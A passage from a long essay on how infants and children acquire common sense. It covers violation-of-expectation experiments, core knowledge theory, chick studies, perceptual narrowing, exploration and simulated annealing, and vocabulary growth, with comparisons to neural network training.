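An infant can pass one of these tests without grasping a general principle. At 3.5 months, infants look longer when a tall object disappears behind a short screen. They don't react when it disappears inside a short container until about 7.5 months, under a short cover until 12 months, or inside a short tube until 14 months. Similarly, they first notice a change in a hidden object's pattern at 7.5 months and a change in its colour at 11.5 months.

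Infants learn a series of rules about support, each more accurate than the last. At four and a half months, they expect a box to fall if nothing holds it up. By six and a half months, they expect it to stay up if at least half of its base rests on something. At about eight months, they learn that less than half is enough if the middle of the base is supported. At about 13 months, they learn that a lopsided box, such as an L-shaped one, can fall even with half of its base supported, because most of the box hangs over the edge.

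Until infants learn the next rule, their current one leads them to some wrong expectations. Infants of seven and a half months look longer when a box balances with only the middle third of its base on a narrow support, which would not surprise an adult. At 11 to 12 months, they look longer when a lopsided box falls just as it should. Both events are physically possible, so the longer looking is good evidence that infants are applying a rule of their own.

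Margoni and colleagues attribute the slow progress to how little detail infants take in. In their account, a young infant who watches an object go into a container doesn't register the object's height, and so can't be surprised when a tall object fits into a short container. Infants gradually learn which features matter for each kind of event by watching and handling objects. Some gaps last even longer. If two balls that differ in size, pattern and colour come out in turn from behind a screen, 12-month-olds are not surprised when the screen drops to show only one.

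### Whether a long look means surprise

Some psychologists think that infants in these experiments react only to how new or familiar an event looks. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, put this objection into a formula for the drawbridge experiment. In their model, *L* is the infant's general level of looking and *P* is the effect of seeing something impossible. *C*ₛ is the effect of a change in the screen's movement since habituation, and *C*ᵦ is the effect of a change in whether a box is present. Each effect counts as a plus if it applies to the event and as a minus if it does not:

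impossible event: *L* − *C*ₛ + *C*ᵦ + *P*

possible event: *L* + *C*ₛ + *C*ᵦ − *P*

The difference between the two is 2*P* − 2*C*ₛ. Infants will therefore look longer at the impossible event if impossibility holds their attention (*P* is positive), but also if they prefer the movement they already know (*C*ₛ is negative). Infants often prefer something familiar when they have not finished taking it in.

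To separate the two effects, Bogartz and colleagues habituated 36 infants to one of three events, including the impossible one, and then tested all of them on four events. How long the infants looked depended on what they had seen before, not on whether the event was possible. In a second experiment with 52 infants, those who had seen the first movement fewer times were more likely to prefer it. On this evidence, the drawbridge result alone does not show that five-month-olds have object permanence.

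Other results are harder to explain by familiarity. Among the youngest infants in the 1987 experiment, only those who had habituated quickly looked longer at the impossible event, whereas a preference for a familiar event they had not finished processing should have been strongest in those who habituated slowly. Infants also look longer at the box left in mid-air without any prior habituation, but not if the hand keeps holding it.

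The best evidence comes from an experiment in which infants aged five and a half months watched toy rabbits. A tall rabbit moved behind a screen that had a window near the top, and came out on the other side without appearing in the window. Infants looked longer at this than at a short rabbit doing the same. But if they had first seen two tall rabbits, one on each side of the screen, the difference disappeared, presumably because they could now explain the event as involving a second rabbit. The test event was the same in both cases, so its visual features alone can't account for the change.

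Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, tested the objection across 76 studies with 1,899 infants aged three to 12 months. Infants looked 1.7 seconds longer at the first expected event, which only looked new, than at the last habituation trial. They looked another 2.1 seconds longer, or about a quarter, at the first unexpected event.

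Different factors predicted the two increases, whereas the same factors should predict both if both came from visual novelty. Infants who habituated faster reacted more to new sights but no more to unexpected events. Younger infants reacted more to unexpected events, but age made no clear difference to their reaction to new sights. Infants therefore seem to respond to unexpectedness as well as to novelty, though the analysis does not include the drawbridge experiments and can't settle that dispute.

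The effect is small, at 0.29 standard deviations. One test for publication bias suggested that some weak results had never been published, and correcting for this reduced the estimate to 0.17. Another test found no such bias. With an effect this small, a study of 20 infants can easily miss a real expectation or exaggerate a weak one.

### From surprise to knowledge

Even a reliable effect does not settle what infants know. Paulus (2022), in *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?*, argues that researchers should abandon the method. He points out that people also look longer at things they fear or like, and that surprise does not reveal exactly which belief an event contradicted. *Amazed or Amused* (2026) cites research in which infants smiled and laughed when people did odd but possible things, so a long look can also mean amusement. Paulus also cites a computer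 model that reproduced the drawbridge results using only rising and falling activation, without any concept of an object.

Paulus also objects that much older children fail tests of the same knowledge. In a study by Bruce Hood and colleagues, two-year-olds watched a ball drop behind a screen but did not search for it on the shelf that must have stopped it. Defenders of the method can reply that searching is harder than looking. But Paulus argues that if they say this whenever another test gives a conflicting result, no result could count against the infants' supposed knowledge.

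The defence by Margoni and colleagues partly supports him. They give many reasons why infants might fail a test despite having the expectation, including events that move too fast, too many trials, and stress in a strange room. They also discuss a few experiments in which infants looked longer at the *expected* event, and tentatively suggest that the infants were wary of an unfair character or distressed by a violent scene. Each of these explanations is plausible, but together they mean that a negative result from a single laboratory is weak evidence that infants lack the expectation.

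Some evidence suggests that looking times measure something lasting in a child. The infants who reacted most strongly to a violation of solidity at 11 months also reacted most strongly to a violation of support at 17 months. Their reactions at 17 months predicted their parents' reports of how much they wanted explanations for things at age three. A passing preference for certain images is unlikely to explain these links. The method is better at showing that infants distinguish two outcomes for some reason related to how the world works than at showing that they understand a principle as adults do.

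### What large replications found

ManyBabies is a network of laboratories that run the same infant experiment, with the methods and analysis fixed in advance. Its first study, published in 2020, used looking time to test whether infants prefer listening to baby talk over ordinary adult speech. The 2,329 infants, tested in 67 laboratories, preferred baby talk on average, by about a third of a standard deviation. This shows that looking times can give a repeatable result when the sample is large enough.

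The fourth project, ManyBabies4, repeated a well-known 2007 experiment on whether infants prefer characters who help others. In the original, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom put on a puppet show for infants in which a wooden shape with eyes tried to climb a hill. A second shape pushed it up, and a third pushed it down. When the experimenters offered the infants the helper and the hinderer, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper.

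The replication tested 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories, and the analysis included 567 of them, aged five and a half to ten and a half months. About 49% chose the helper, which is no better than chance. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* concludes that the preference is weaker than earlier studies suggested, appears later, or does not exist. The infants watched a video instead of live puppets, but this does not convincingly explain the result, because Hamlin, who leads the project, had found the effect with a video before.

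The result concerns what infants like, measured by reaching, so it does not directly affect findings about what they expect of objects. It is still a reason for caution about any finding based on a dozen or two infants from one laboratory. The evidence on infants' expectations about goals is also mixed. A replication across several laboratories, which Paulus cites, tracked infants' eyes as they watched an action and found that they anticipated the path it had taken before, not its goal. Kunin and colleagues, however, found no significant difference between studies of objects and studies of people in how much longer infants looked at unexpected events than at expected ones.

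There is strong evidence that infants under a year old react to violations of basic physical regularities, though the exact age at which they start reacting to each one is uncertain. The evidence that they have expectations about simple actions is fairly good. The claim that they prefer helpers no longer has good support.

### Core knowledge and general learning

The Harvard psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, one of the researchers behind the drawbridge experiment, explains infants' earliest expectations with her core knowledge theory, which holds that infants start with a few specialised systems, each for one part of the world. She describes six in the preface to her book *What Babies Know*, an extract of which appears in Chinese in the Beijing newspaper 新京报's article *《婴儿知道什么》* (2026). She considers the systems for places, objects and approximate number well established, and proposes those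 for the forms of living things, agents and social partners more tentatively.

Spelke calls the systems innate, meaning that each one works the first time an infant meets the things it deals with. She thinks they evolved over hundreds of millions of years, are shared with other animals, and remain active throughout life. They are also limited. The object system, for example, represents solid things that hold together, persist and move only when something touches them, but not animals or most details of an object's appearance.

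A rival view is that infants begin with no knowledge of objects and learn about them by picking up statistical regularities in whatever they see. Their slow progress with containers and supports fits this view well, but it also fits Spelke's theory, since she doesn't claim that infants are born with rules about specific things such as tubes. The two views differ on whether infants must also learn the earliest and most general expectations, such as solidity and continuity.

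At the newborn rate of eight and a half waking hours a day, an infant has been awake for about 650 hours by two and a half months, and has repeatedly seen people and things pass behind one another. A positive result at this age therefore can't show that the expectation is innate. Studies of newborns provide stronger evidence, and Stahl and Feigenson (2017), in *Expectancy violations promote learning in young children*, note that core knowledge is sometimes visible at birth. In a 2009 study, Véronique Izard and colleagues played newborns sequences of four or 12 sounds, and the newborns looked longer at pictures with the matching number of objects. This supports an early sense of approximate number, but the study didn't test whether newborns expect objects to be solid.

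### The state of the brain at two months

Brain scans can show what infants' brains distinguish before their behaviour reveals it. Science 2.0's *At 2 Months, Babies Can Categorize Objects* (2026) reports that Cliona O'Doherty and colleagues scanned the brains of 130 two-month-olds. The infants lay on a beanbag, wearing headphones to block the scanner's noise. For 15 to 20 minutes, they looked at bright pictures from 12 categories, including cats, birds, trees, rubber ducks and shopping carts. Activity in the ventrotemporal cortex, a region on the underside of the brain that adults use to recognise things, already differed by category.

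By then, the infants had been awake for only about 500 hours and few had probably seen many shopping carts, so their brains were probably responding to general visual features that separate one kind of thing from another. The finding doesn't show that they knew what a cat is or does, or whether their brains were organised this way at birth or became so during those 500 hours.

### Chicks raised in controlled worlds

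Justin Wood and colleagues at Indiana University raise chicks in a world where objects are never hidden from view, which no one can do with children. Chicks can see and walk within hours of hatching. They hatch in darkness and go straight into a chamber with screens for walls, so a computer controls every object they see. Chicks become attached to the first moving object they see, so the researchers can tell whether a chick recognises that object by watching which screen it approaches.

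In a 2013 experiment, chicks that had seen only one virtual object, from a narrow range of angles, could still recognise it from new angles. Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood gave neural networks the same task in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023). They built a copy of the chicks' chamber in a video game engine, recorded what a chick moving around in it would see, and trained the networks on those images by self-supervised learning. The networks also learned to recognise the object from new angles, so a general learning method can acquire this ability from as little visual data as a chick gets.

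In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) raised some chicks in a world where no object ever hid another, and these chicks still passed tests of object permanence. Other chicks grew up in a world where objects jumped from one place to another whenever they were out of sight. After thousands of such events and not a single normal one, these chicks still behaved as if hidden objects stay where they are. They can't have learned this from what they saw, so it must have developed before hatching, under the control of the genome.

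The chicks provide the clearest support for Spelke's theory, at least for one expectation in one species. A chick has to follow its mother from its first day, while a human infant can't move around on its own for months, so humans may have evolved to learn more from experience. Spelke's claim that the object system is ancient and shared among animals makes it reasonable to compare chicks with infants, but it doesn't prove that the finding holds for infants.

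### What an age says about data

If infants have an expectation at a certain age, the experience they have had by then is the most they could have needed to form it, given what they started with. A five-month-old in the drawbridge experiment had been awake for about 1,400 hours. At the corrected rate for the optic nerve, that comes to between seven and eight terabytes of visual signal, less than a tenth of the total for a four-year-old. The largest video model tested in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) had trained on 1.73 million hours of video but told possible from impossible events only 52% of the time.

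Infants may need much less experience than the limit. They may have an expectation before any test can detect it. For example, six-month-olds at first failed the test with the jumping character, but passed when the animation gave better cues to depth. An expectation may also appear only once some part of the body matures. Four-and-a-half-month-old boys failed one test of solidity that girls passed, apparently because boys' depth perception develops more slowly. If human infants are like Wood's chicks, object permanence may require no visual experience.

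The limit also applies only to the ability that the test measured. The drawbridge experiment, taken at face value, shows that 1,400 hours are enough for an infant to expect a box to block a screen. But infants take until 14 months, or roughly 4,000 waking hours, to see that a tall object can't disappear into a short tube.

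## How learning is broad at first and selective later

While infants are learning to notice how tall a tube is, they are losing the ability to hear some differences between speech sounds. This loss, the pruning of connections in the brain, the shift from exploring to getting things done, and the growth of focused attention have different causes and happen at different ages, from the first year of life to about thirty. Writers on childhood often mention them together, as if they were all one process of the mind becoming less flexible.

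### Losing foreign sounds and unfamiliar faces

In perceptual narrowing, infants lose the ability to tell apart kinds of sounds or faces that they don't encounter around them. Janet Werker and Richard Tees demonstrated this in 1984 with two Hindi consonants that English speakers both hear as *t*. Speakers make one with the tongue against the teeth and the other with the tongue curled back towards the roof of the mouth. According to *A Mechanistic Approach to Cross-Domain Perceptual Narrowing*, infants of six to eight months from English-speaking homes told the two apart as well as Hindi-speaking adults did. Infants of 10 to 12 months from English-speaking homes could not tell them apart.

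The age at which infants lose the ability to hear differences that their own language doesn't use depends on the kind of sound. *Perceptual Narrowing in Speech and Face Recognition* puts the loss at around six months for vowels, six to nine months for the tones that distinguish words in languages such as Chinese, and 10 to 12 months for consonants. Over the same period, infants get better at hearing the differences that their own language uses.

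Face recognition also becomes more selective. *Is face processing species-specific during the first year of life?* (Pascalis, de Haan and Nelson, 2002) tested 30 six-month-olds, 30 nine-month-olds and 11 adults. Each participant looked at a face and then saw it again beside a new one. The six-month-olds looked longer at the new face whether the faces were human or monkey, but the nine-month-olds and adults did so only with human faces. Infants also become more selective among human faces. White infants could tell apart individual faces within each of four ethnic groups at three months, within two at six months, and only within their own at nine months.

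One explanation is that infants learn what to pay attention to. *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy* describes an account in which infants come to focus on features that identify the people around them but are less useful for identifying monkeys. Ignoring a difference can make learning more efficient. An English-learning infant who treats both Hindi consonants as *t* can count every pronunciation of "top" as an example of the same word.

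Training can prevent the loss. *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy* describes a 2009 study by Lisa Scott and Alexandra Monesson in which parents showed infants picture books of monkeys between six and nine months. Infants whose books gave each monkey its own name could still tell monkeys apart at nine months, but infants whose books labelled every animal "monkey" could not. Infants seem to need a reason to tell the faces apart as well as the chance to see them. *Perceptual Training Prevents the Emergence of the Other Race Effect during Infancy* reports that picture books of Chinese faces also helped white infants keep the ability to tell such faces apart. *Plasticity of face processing in infancy* cites evidence that some experience with a foreign language from nine months helps infants tell its sounds apart at 12 months.

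The ability can also come back. In *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception*, 12-month-olds could again tell monkeys apart by their voices after two weeks of training. Ross Flom and his students at Brigham Young University found that 12-month-olds could tell monkey faces apart without training if they first looked at one for 40 seconds, but not if they looked for only 20. BYU News' *Babies* quotes Flom as rejecting the assumption that the ability is "permanently lost". Infants who fail the usual test may therefore be slower at the task rather than incapable of it.

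Narrowing does not seem to be a single change across all the senses. *Bilingual Infants Demonstrate Perceptual Flexibility in Phoneme Discrimination* found that infants who hear two languages stay flexible about speech sounds but not about faces. *Is Visual Perceptual Narrowing an Obligatory Developmental Process?* cites recent findings that cast doubt on how general narrowing is, especially in vision. The evidence supports the idea that infants shift their attention towards useful differences, and that later experience can partly reverse this shift.

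### Making too many connections and removing some

Synaptic pruning is the removal of synapses, the connections between neurons, after an early period in which too many form. The neurologist Peter Huttenlocher measured it by counting synapses under an electron microscope in brain tissue from people who had died at different ages. In work from 1979 to 1997, he found that the timing differs between regions of the cortex, the brain's outer layer.

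| Region | Density of synapses is highest | Density reaches the adult level |
|---|---|---|
| Auditory cortex | About 3 months | By 12 years |
| Visual cortex | About 8 months | About 11 years |
| Prefrontal cortex, used in planning and self-control | After 15 months | Middle of adolescence |

Zdravko Petanjek and colleagues reported in 2011 that pruning in the prefrontal cortex lasts longer than this. They counted spines, tiny bumps on neurons where most excitatory synapses are found, in the brains of people from newborns to the very old. Spines were two to three times as dense in childhood as in adulthood, and their density kept falling until about age 30.

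Synaptic pruning is unlikely to cause perceptual narrowing, because infants lose the ability to tell foreign consonants apart by their first birthday, and most of the pruning in the auditory cortex comes years later.

Pruning can remove synapses without deleting knowledge. Many of the extra synapses form before the child has had the relevant experience, so they can't yet contain any knowledge from it. A child's knowledge is spread over many synapses, so removing one would not erase a particular fact. People also keep learning new words and skills throughout the years of pruning. Engineers can likewise remove most of the connections from a trained artificial network with little loss of accuracy, if they choose the right ones.

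Pruning may also save energy. A four-year-old's brain uses more than 60% of the body's calories at rest, compared with about 20% in an adult, according to *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* (Gopnik, 2020). The psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that strengthening some connections and removing others makes the brain more efficient and controlled but less flexible, and she connects this with a change in how people learn. The connection is plausible but hard to test, because the synapse counts come from autopsies, so no one can compare them with how the same children went on to learn.

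### Childhood as a time to explore

Exploration means trying uncertain options to gain information, and exploitation means using the option already known to be good. A child at a playground can go back to a favourite slide or try a new climbing frame. The climbing frame may be less fun today, but the child can use what they learn on every later visit. Exploration is therefore most useful to someone who knows little and has a long future.

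Gopnik argues that human childhood evolved to take advantage of this. Children can explore because adults feed and protect them, and when they grow up they use what they have learned. Chimpanzees produce as much food as they eat by about age seven, but humans in foraging societies are not self-sufficient until at least 15. Protection seems to affect exploration directly. Adult rats avoid a signal that comes before a shock, but young rats will approach it, especially when their mother is present. Researchers have found that a parent's presence has a similar effect on preschoolers.

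People also have to explore possible explanations. Gopnik compares the way they do this over a lifetime to simulated annealing, a search method named after the heating and slow cooling of metal. The program starts with one candidate solution and tries random changes to it. It keeps every change that improves the solution. If a change makes the solution worse by an amount Δ, the program keeps it with probability

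*p* = e^(−Δ/*T*),

where *T* is called the temperature. When Δ is 1, the program accepts the change 61% of the time at a temperature of 2, but less than 1% of the time at 0.2. The program starts hot and gradually cools.

Accepting worse solutions helps because a search that accepts only improvements can get stuck at a local optimum, a solution better than those near it but worse than one further away. In the same way, a hiker in fog who always walks uphill may end up on a small hill and never reach the mountain behind it. A high temperature lets the program leave a local optimum, and a low temperature keeps it at a better solution once it has found one. If children search for explanations at a higher temperature than adults, they should sometimes find unusual explanations that adults miss.

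### Rules that children find and adults miss

Gopnik, O'Grady and colleagues (2017), in *Changes in cognitive flexibility and hypothesis search across human life history*, tested this with a box that lit up and played music when the experimenter put certain blocks, called "blickets", on it. One group saw that single blocks never worked and that the box needed two particular blocks together. They then watched new blocks whose effects fitted both this rule and the more usual one, in which each blicket works alone. One of the new blocks could be a blicket only if the box needed a combination, and the share who called it a blicket was 92% at age four, 56% at six to seven, 60% at nine to 11, 28% at 12 to 14, and 25% among adults.

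Adults may do worse simply because they know more. Suppose that what the participants saw is 20 times as likely if the box needs a combination as it is if the box responds to one thing at a time. A child who starts out thinking both rules equally likely should end up 95% sure of the combination. An adult who starts out giving it a one in a hundred chance should end up only 17% sure, even after reasoning perfectly. The adult's prior is useful for ordinary machines, which usually respond to one thing at a time, and misleads only in an unusual case like this one.

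A second experiment suggests that accumulated knowledge is not the whole explanation. Participants heard about dolls that played on risky toys or refused to, and were asked to explain the dolls' behaviour. With no evidence either way, 12- to 14-year-olds tended to cite the doll's personality, as adults did. But when the evidence favoured the situation, for example when every doll played on one toy and avoided the other, they changed their explanation more readily than either adults or six-year-olds. Gopnik and colleagues suggest that adolescence could be an extra round of annealing for social matters. That would fit the result, but the theory is harder to disprove if it allows reheating in one subject and not in another.

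### Paying for better evidence

Children can also learn more than adults because they are willing to lose something. In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task*, Liquin and Gopnik (2022) showed players a series of blocks, and the players decided whether to put each one on a machine. A good block earned a star or sticker, and a bad one lost two. Each block was black or white and had stripes or spots, and only one of the four combinations was bad. A player who loses on a white striped block may decide that all white blocks are bad and avoid them. The player is then in what psychologists call a learning trap, because they never find out that white spotted blocks earn rewards.

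In the third of the paper's studies, 64 children and 45 adults guessed whether each of the first four blocks was good before seeing the result. Children and adults made similar guesses but acted on them differently. When four- and five-year-olds expected a block to be bad, they still tried it about 76% of the time, compared with 29% for six- and seven-year-olds and 6% for adults. They were much more likely than adults to learn which blocks were good, but they ended with fewer rewards, an average of 8.75 compared with 11.16 for adults.

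Liquin and Gopnik then showed the players a fixed set of blocks instead of letting them choose. After seeing all four kinds of block, as a typical child would, 59% of children and 43% of adults gave the correct rule. When they saw only the three kinds that a typical adult would try, 16% of children and 6% of adults did. With the same evidence, the age groups did not differ significantly. In this task, children collected better data than adults, which lowered their scores, but they did not learn more from the same data.

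The children may not have learned a general rule. When the experimenters asked about blocks of a new colour, the difference between children and adults was no longer significant, so some children may just have remembered which blocks were good. In the first three studies, the children could see the blocks they had already tried, sorted into good and bad, while adults had no such reminder. The reminder may have helped them on the final questions, but it can't easily explain why they tried blocks they expected to be bad. Perhaps they enjoyed making the machine respond and learned as a by-product.

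### From age five to 55

Exploring more does not always produce better results. *Developmental changes in exploration resemble stochastic optimization* (Giron, Ciranka and colleagues, 2023) analysed how 281 people aged five to 55 searched a grid of 64 squares for high rewards. Each player had 25 choices per round and could pick the same square repeatedly. Neighbouring squares had similar rewards, so a good square suggested that others were nearby.

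The researchers fitted a learning model to each person's choices. For each square, it estimates the expected reward *m* and the uncertainty *v*, and gives the square a value

*q* = *m* + *β*√*v*.

The higher *β* is, the more a player favors uncertain squares. The probability of choosing a square is proportional to e^(*q*/*τ*), where *τ* is the temperature, so a high *τ* makes choices more random. A third number, *λ*, sets how much a reward on one square changes what the player expects from more distant squares.

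All three numbers changed quickly in childhood and then levelled off. Randomness fell until about age eight, attraction to uncertainty fell until about nine, and generalisation from one square to others grew until about 13. The youngest children kept opening new squares even after finding good ones, and their average reward fell towards the end of a round. This extra exploration did not lead them to better squares than older players found.

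Giron and colleagues ran simulated annealing and a related method to search for the best values of the three numbers, starting from those of five- and six-year-olds. The best-performing program followed a path similar to human development until adolescence, and none of the programs reliably ended up with better rewards than adults. But any method that improves on the children's values would move towards better ones, so the similarity is only weak evidence for annealing in particular. The study also compared different people at each age instead of following the same people as they grew up.

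*Computational Approaches Reveal Developmental Shifts in Exploratory Play* found that, in free play, older children moved between the possible uses of a new toy more readily than younger ones, who tended to stick with one. So although young children are more willing than adults to try something that may turn out badly, they don't always try a wider range of things. *Novelty and uncertainty differentially drive exploration across development* notes that the cause of the later shift towards exploitation is still unclear.

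### A curriculum that infants make for themselves

Exploration affects which data a child gets, and from the first year children do not explore at random. In a 2015 experiment, Stahl and Feigenson showed 11-month-olds a toy that seemed to pass through a wall or float in the air. Given a choice between this toy and a new one, the infants spent more time on the toy that had surprised them. Those who had seen it pass through the wall tended to bang it, while those who had seen it float tended to drop it. The surprised infants were also better at learning what sound the toy made than infants who had seen it behave normally.

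These infants apparently used their expectations to decide what to investigate. A preference for certain images would not explain why they tested the toy in a way that matched the impossible event, so it is less likely that they looked longer at such events only because of their appearance.

By the age of four, children also take account of how much they are learning. *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* found that they were drawn both to new activities and to those where they were learning the most. A learner who follows this rule doesn't spend long on things it has already mastered, or on things it can't learn at all, such as the flicker on an untuned television. In effect, the child follows a curriculum that gets harder as they improve.

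### What the body and attention let in

A child's body affects what data the child receives, even when the child is not trying to learn. The psychologist Chen Yu recalls in *Baby Geniuses* (Oppenheimer, 2026) that when he put cameras on his own children's heads, he discovered they often couldn't see what he was pointing at. Posture also changes the view, since a crawling infant sees mostly the floor and a walking infant sees more of the room.

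Toddlers' short arms help them learn the names of objects. In a 2011 study, Linda Smith, Yu and Alfredo Pereira recorded toddlers and parents playing with toys at a table. Parents could usually see all the toys, at similar sizes. Toddlers held one toy close to their faces, where it often hid the others. A toy 10 centimetres wide fills about 28 degrees of the view at 20 centimetres, but less than 10 degrees at 60. Smith and Yu later found that a toddler learned a toy's name better if the parent said it while the toy dominated the toddler's view. Holding the toy close removes most of the uncertainty about what the word refers to.

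Pointing can have a similar effect. When Yu's team tracked the eyes of parents and toddlers looking at picture books, the toddlers' own pointing reduced uncertainty about word meanings more than their parents' pointing did.

Young children have a narrow view, but their attention is less selective. In 2017, Daniel Plebanek and Vladimir Sloutsky showed two overlapping shapes to adults and to four- and five-year-olds, and asked them to watch one. When that shape changed, adults noticed 94% of the time and children 86%. When the other shape changed, children noticed 77% of the time and adults only 63%. A narrow view reduces the number of things a toddler has to deal with, while broad attention lets a preschooler learn about things that did not seem to matter. A single change from broad to narrow therefore cannot describe how both view and attention develop.

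### Helpless infants and pretraining

A foal walks on the day it is born, while a human infant takes about a year. *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model* (Cusack, Ranzato and Charvet, 2024) proposes that this delay helps infants learn. A foundation model is a large neural network that developers pretrain on general data and then adapt to many tasks. Cusack and colleagues think that infants do something similar during their helpless months, using self-supervised learning to form representations of the world before they have to act on it.

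Cusack and colleagues conclude that the human brain is ready to learn at birth. By then it has formed most of its neurons and long-distance connections, and scans show networks like those of adults, including some for higher thought. After comparing the timing of 271 events in brain development across 18 mammals, they reject the usual explanation for babies' helplessness, which is that humans are born with immature brains because a larger head would not fit through the pelvis of an animal that walks upright.

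Infants know too few words to learn from labels, and they can do too little to learn much from reward. But their senses provide plenty of data, which is all that self-supervised learning requires. Experiments with simulated robots suggest that delaying action can help even with learning to move. A network trained by reward to walk must be retrained to run, but one first trained by observation, without acting, adapts more easily to several tasks.

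Annealing predicts only a fall in randomness, but Cusack and colleagues also expect the kind of learning to change towards the end of the first year, when other brain systems start to connect what the infant has learned to words and actions. Nobody has yet tested this by following infants' brains through the change.

Some evidence counts against a sharp division between broad and selective learning. Infants look longer at impossible events from two and a half months, so what they have learned already affects where they look. Cusack and colleagues acknowledge that infants choose what to look at, and that macaques, which are helpless for less time, represent objects much as humans do. Infants may also walk late because balancing on two legs is difficult. Wood's chicks learned to recognise objects without any helpless period. Helplessness may still allow infants to learn more, but their motor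 delay could have another cause.

### How far training resembles childhood

Training a language model resembles annealing in one way. After a short warm-up, developers usually make the adjustments to the network smaller as training goes on, so it changes a lot early and little later. But they set this schedule in advance for the whole network, whereas the timing in children depends on what they are learning. A child loses the ability to tell foreign vowels apart months before foreign consonants, and may become more flexible again in reasoning about people at 13.

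The order of the data is different too. Developers usually shuffle the text, so a network may be trained on a physics paper before a nursery rhyme, though some developers save their best material for the end or try other curricula. A child's data change as the child does. A crawling baby sees the floor up close, and later a child may focus on a toy that has just done something surprising. The comparison with pretraining therefore fits the type of learning better than the way a child gets data.

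Artificial networks can nevertheless have sensitive periods, when a lack of normal experience does lasting damage. In 2019, Alessandro Achille, Matteo Rovere and Stefano Soatto trained networks to recognise objects, first in blurred pictures and then in sharp ones, to imitate a child born with cataracts that are later removed. If the switch came too late, the networks never caught up with those trained only on sharp pictures. The same amount of blur later in training did much less harm. These networks did not grow or lose connections as a brain does, so a learner can have a sensitive period without physically maturing. Some sensitive periods in childhood may likewise result from earlier learning, and we cannot tell from the age at which one ends whether growth or experience ended it.

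## What is acquired between two and twenty

Infants start to understand words while they are still losing the ability to tell foreign consonants apart. After that, the parts of common sense develop at very different speeds. By the age of five, most children can predict what a mistaken person will do, but many still cannot invent a simple tool at eight. Self-control improves until about 18 to 20, and vocabulary is still growing at 60.

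### The first words

In *At 6–9 months, human infants know the meanings of many common nouns*, Bergelson and Swingley (2012) tested 33 infants, who each sat on a parent's lap in front of a screen. On some trials it showed two pictures, such as a banana and some hair. The parent named one of them, and an eye tracker recorded where the infant looked. The researchers compared how much the infant looked at the banana after hearing "banana" and after hearing "hair", so a general liking for bananas could not produce the result. Of the 33 infants, 26 looked more, on average, at a picture when it was named. Their parents had not noticed this knowledge. When given a checklist of 395 words, the parents' most common answer was that their child understood none.

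In *Early word comprehension in infants*, the same researchers, Bergelson and Swingley (2015), found the effect again with new words and 49 infants. Studies in German and Norwegian found weaker evidence. In *No Evidence of Robust Noun-Referent Associations*, Steil, Friedrich and Schild (2021) tested 42 infants from German-speaking homes with an unfamiliar male voice and found no overall preference for the named picture. *Word knowledge in six- to nine-month-old Norwegian infants?* found understanding only when one of the two words was more common than the other, which gives infants an extra clue. Infants probably know something about a few words at six to nine months, but not enough to show it under all conditions. Both American experiments found a large improvement at about 14 months.

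Speech comes later and then speeds up. A study quoted in ParentData's *More on the CDC Developmental Milestones* gives a median of 55 spoken words at 16 months, 225 at 23 months and at least 569 at 30 months. That is about 0.8 new words a day over the first interval and at least 1.6 over the second.

Children also get better at using the words they know. Frank, Marchman and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous developmental changes in word recognition and language learning across early childhood*, combined 26 sets of eye-tracking data from 2,555 English-speaking children aged six months to five years. The children saw two familiar objects and heard a sentence such as "Look at the ball!" Older children looked at the ball sooner and for longer, and their performance varied less from trial to trial. Reaction time *T* fell with age roughly as a power law,

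*T* = *a* × age^(−*b*),

where *a* and *b* are constants. If *b* were 0.2, for example, every doubling of age would cut the reaction time by 13%, so a child would improve by the same proportion between one and two as between two and four. Adults practising a new skill often follow the same curve. It fits the idea that recognising words is a skill which improves with practice, and it gives no age at which the skill is complete.

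Quick recognition could help a child learn more words. A child who hears "Can you put the ball in the crate?" and recognises "ball" at once has more time to work out what a crate is. Children who recognised words faster at the start went on to gain words faster. But those whose speed improved most did not gain more words than others. Frank and colleagues therefore found no support for a cycle in which speed and vocabulary keep increasing each other, though their data may have been too sparse to detect one.

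### Forty-two thousand words by twenty

Researchers estimate the size of a schoolchild's vocabulary from a sample, because nobody can test a child on every word. In *How many words do children know?*, Segbers and Schroeder gave 471 German pupils and 30 young adults a list of 100 real words and 24 invented ones, and asked which they knew. To convert scores into totals, they simulated 70,000 vocabularies of known sizes by drawing words from 500 children's books, with common words more likely to be included. They calculated how each simulated vocabulary would score on the test and matched the participants' scores to these.

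In *How Many Words Do We Know?* (2016), Brysbaert, Stevens and colleagues tested the English vocabulary of 221,268 people online, using a similar method. Both studies counted lemmas, which are words without their inflections, so "walk" and "walked" count once, but "effort" and "effortlessly" count separately. A word family groups related lemmas like these together. The average 20-year-old American knew 42,000 lemmas from only 11,100 word families, which works out at 1.7 new families a day from the age of two.

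| Age | Words known | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 55 | English words the child says |
| 30 months | 569 or more | English words the child says |
| 6 to 7 years | 5,900 | German lemmas recognised |
| 8 years | 11,200 | German lemmas recognised |
| 10 years | 18,800 | German lemmas recognised |
| 13 years | 38,000 | German lemmas recognised |
| 22 years | 73,600 | German lemmas recognised |
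| 20 years | 42,000 | English lemmas recognised |
| 60 years | 48,200 | English lemmas recognised |

The German totals for adults are higher partly because German writes many compounds as single words. The English figure fits the 40,000 words that Mollica and Piantadosi assumed, but it is a high estimate, because participants only had to recognise a word and people who volunteer for a vocabulary test probably know more words than most. Vocabulary size also varies widely among 20-year-olds, from 27,100 lemmas at the fifth percentile to 51,700 at the 95th.

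Vocabulary keeps growing through adulthood. Americans gain about 6,000 lemmas between 20 and 60, and *Prevalence norms for 40,777 Catalan words* reports a similar increase, from an average of 22,000 words at age 18 to over 28,000 at 75. A 20-year-old already knows most of the words a 60-year-old knows, but a child starting school knows only a small fraction of them.

### What other people believe

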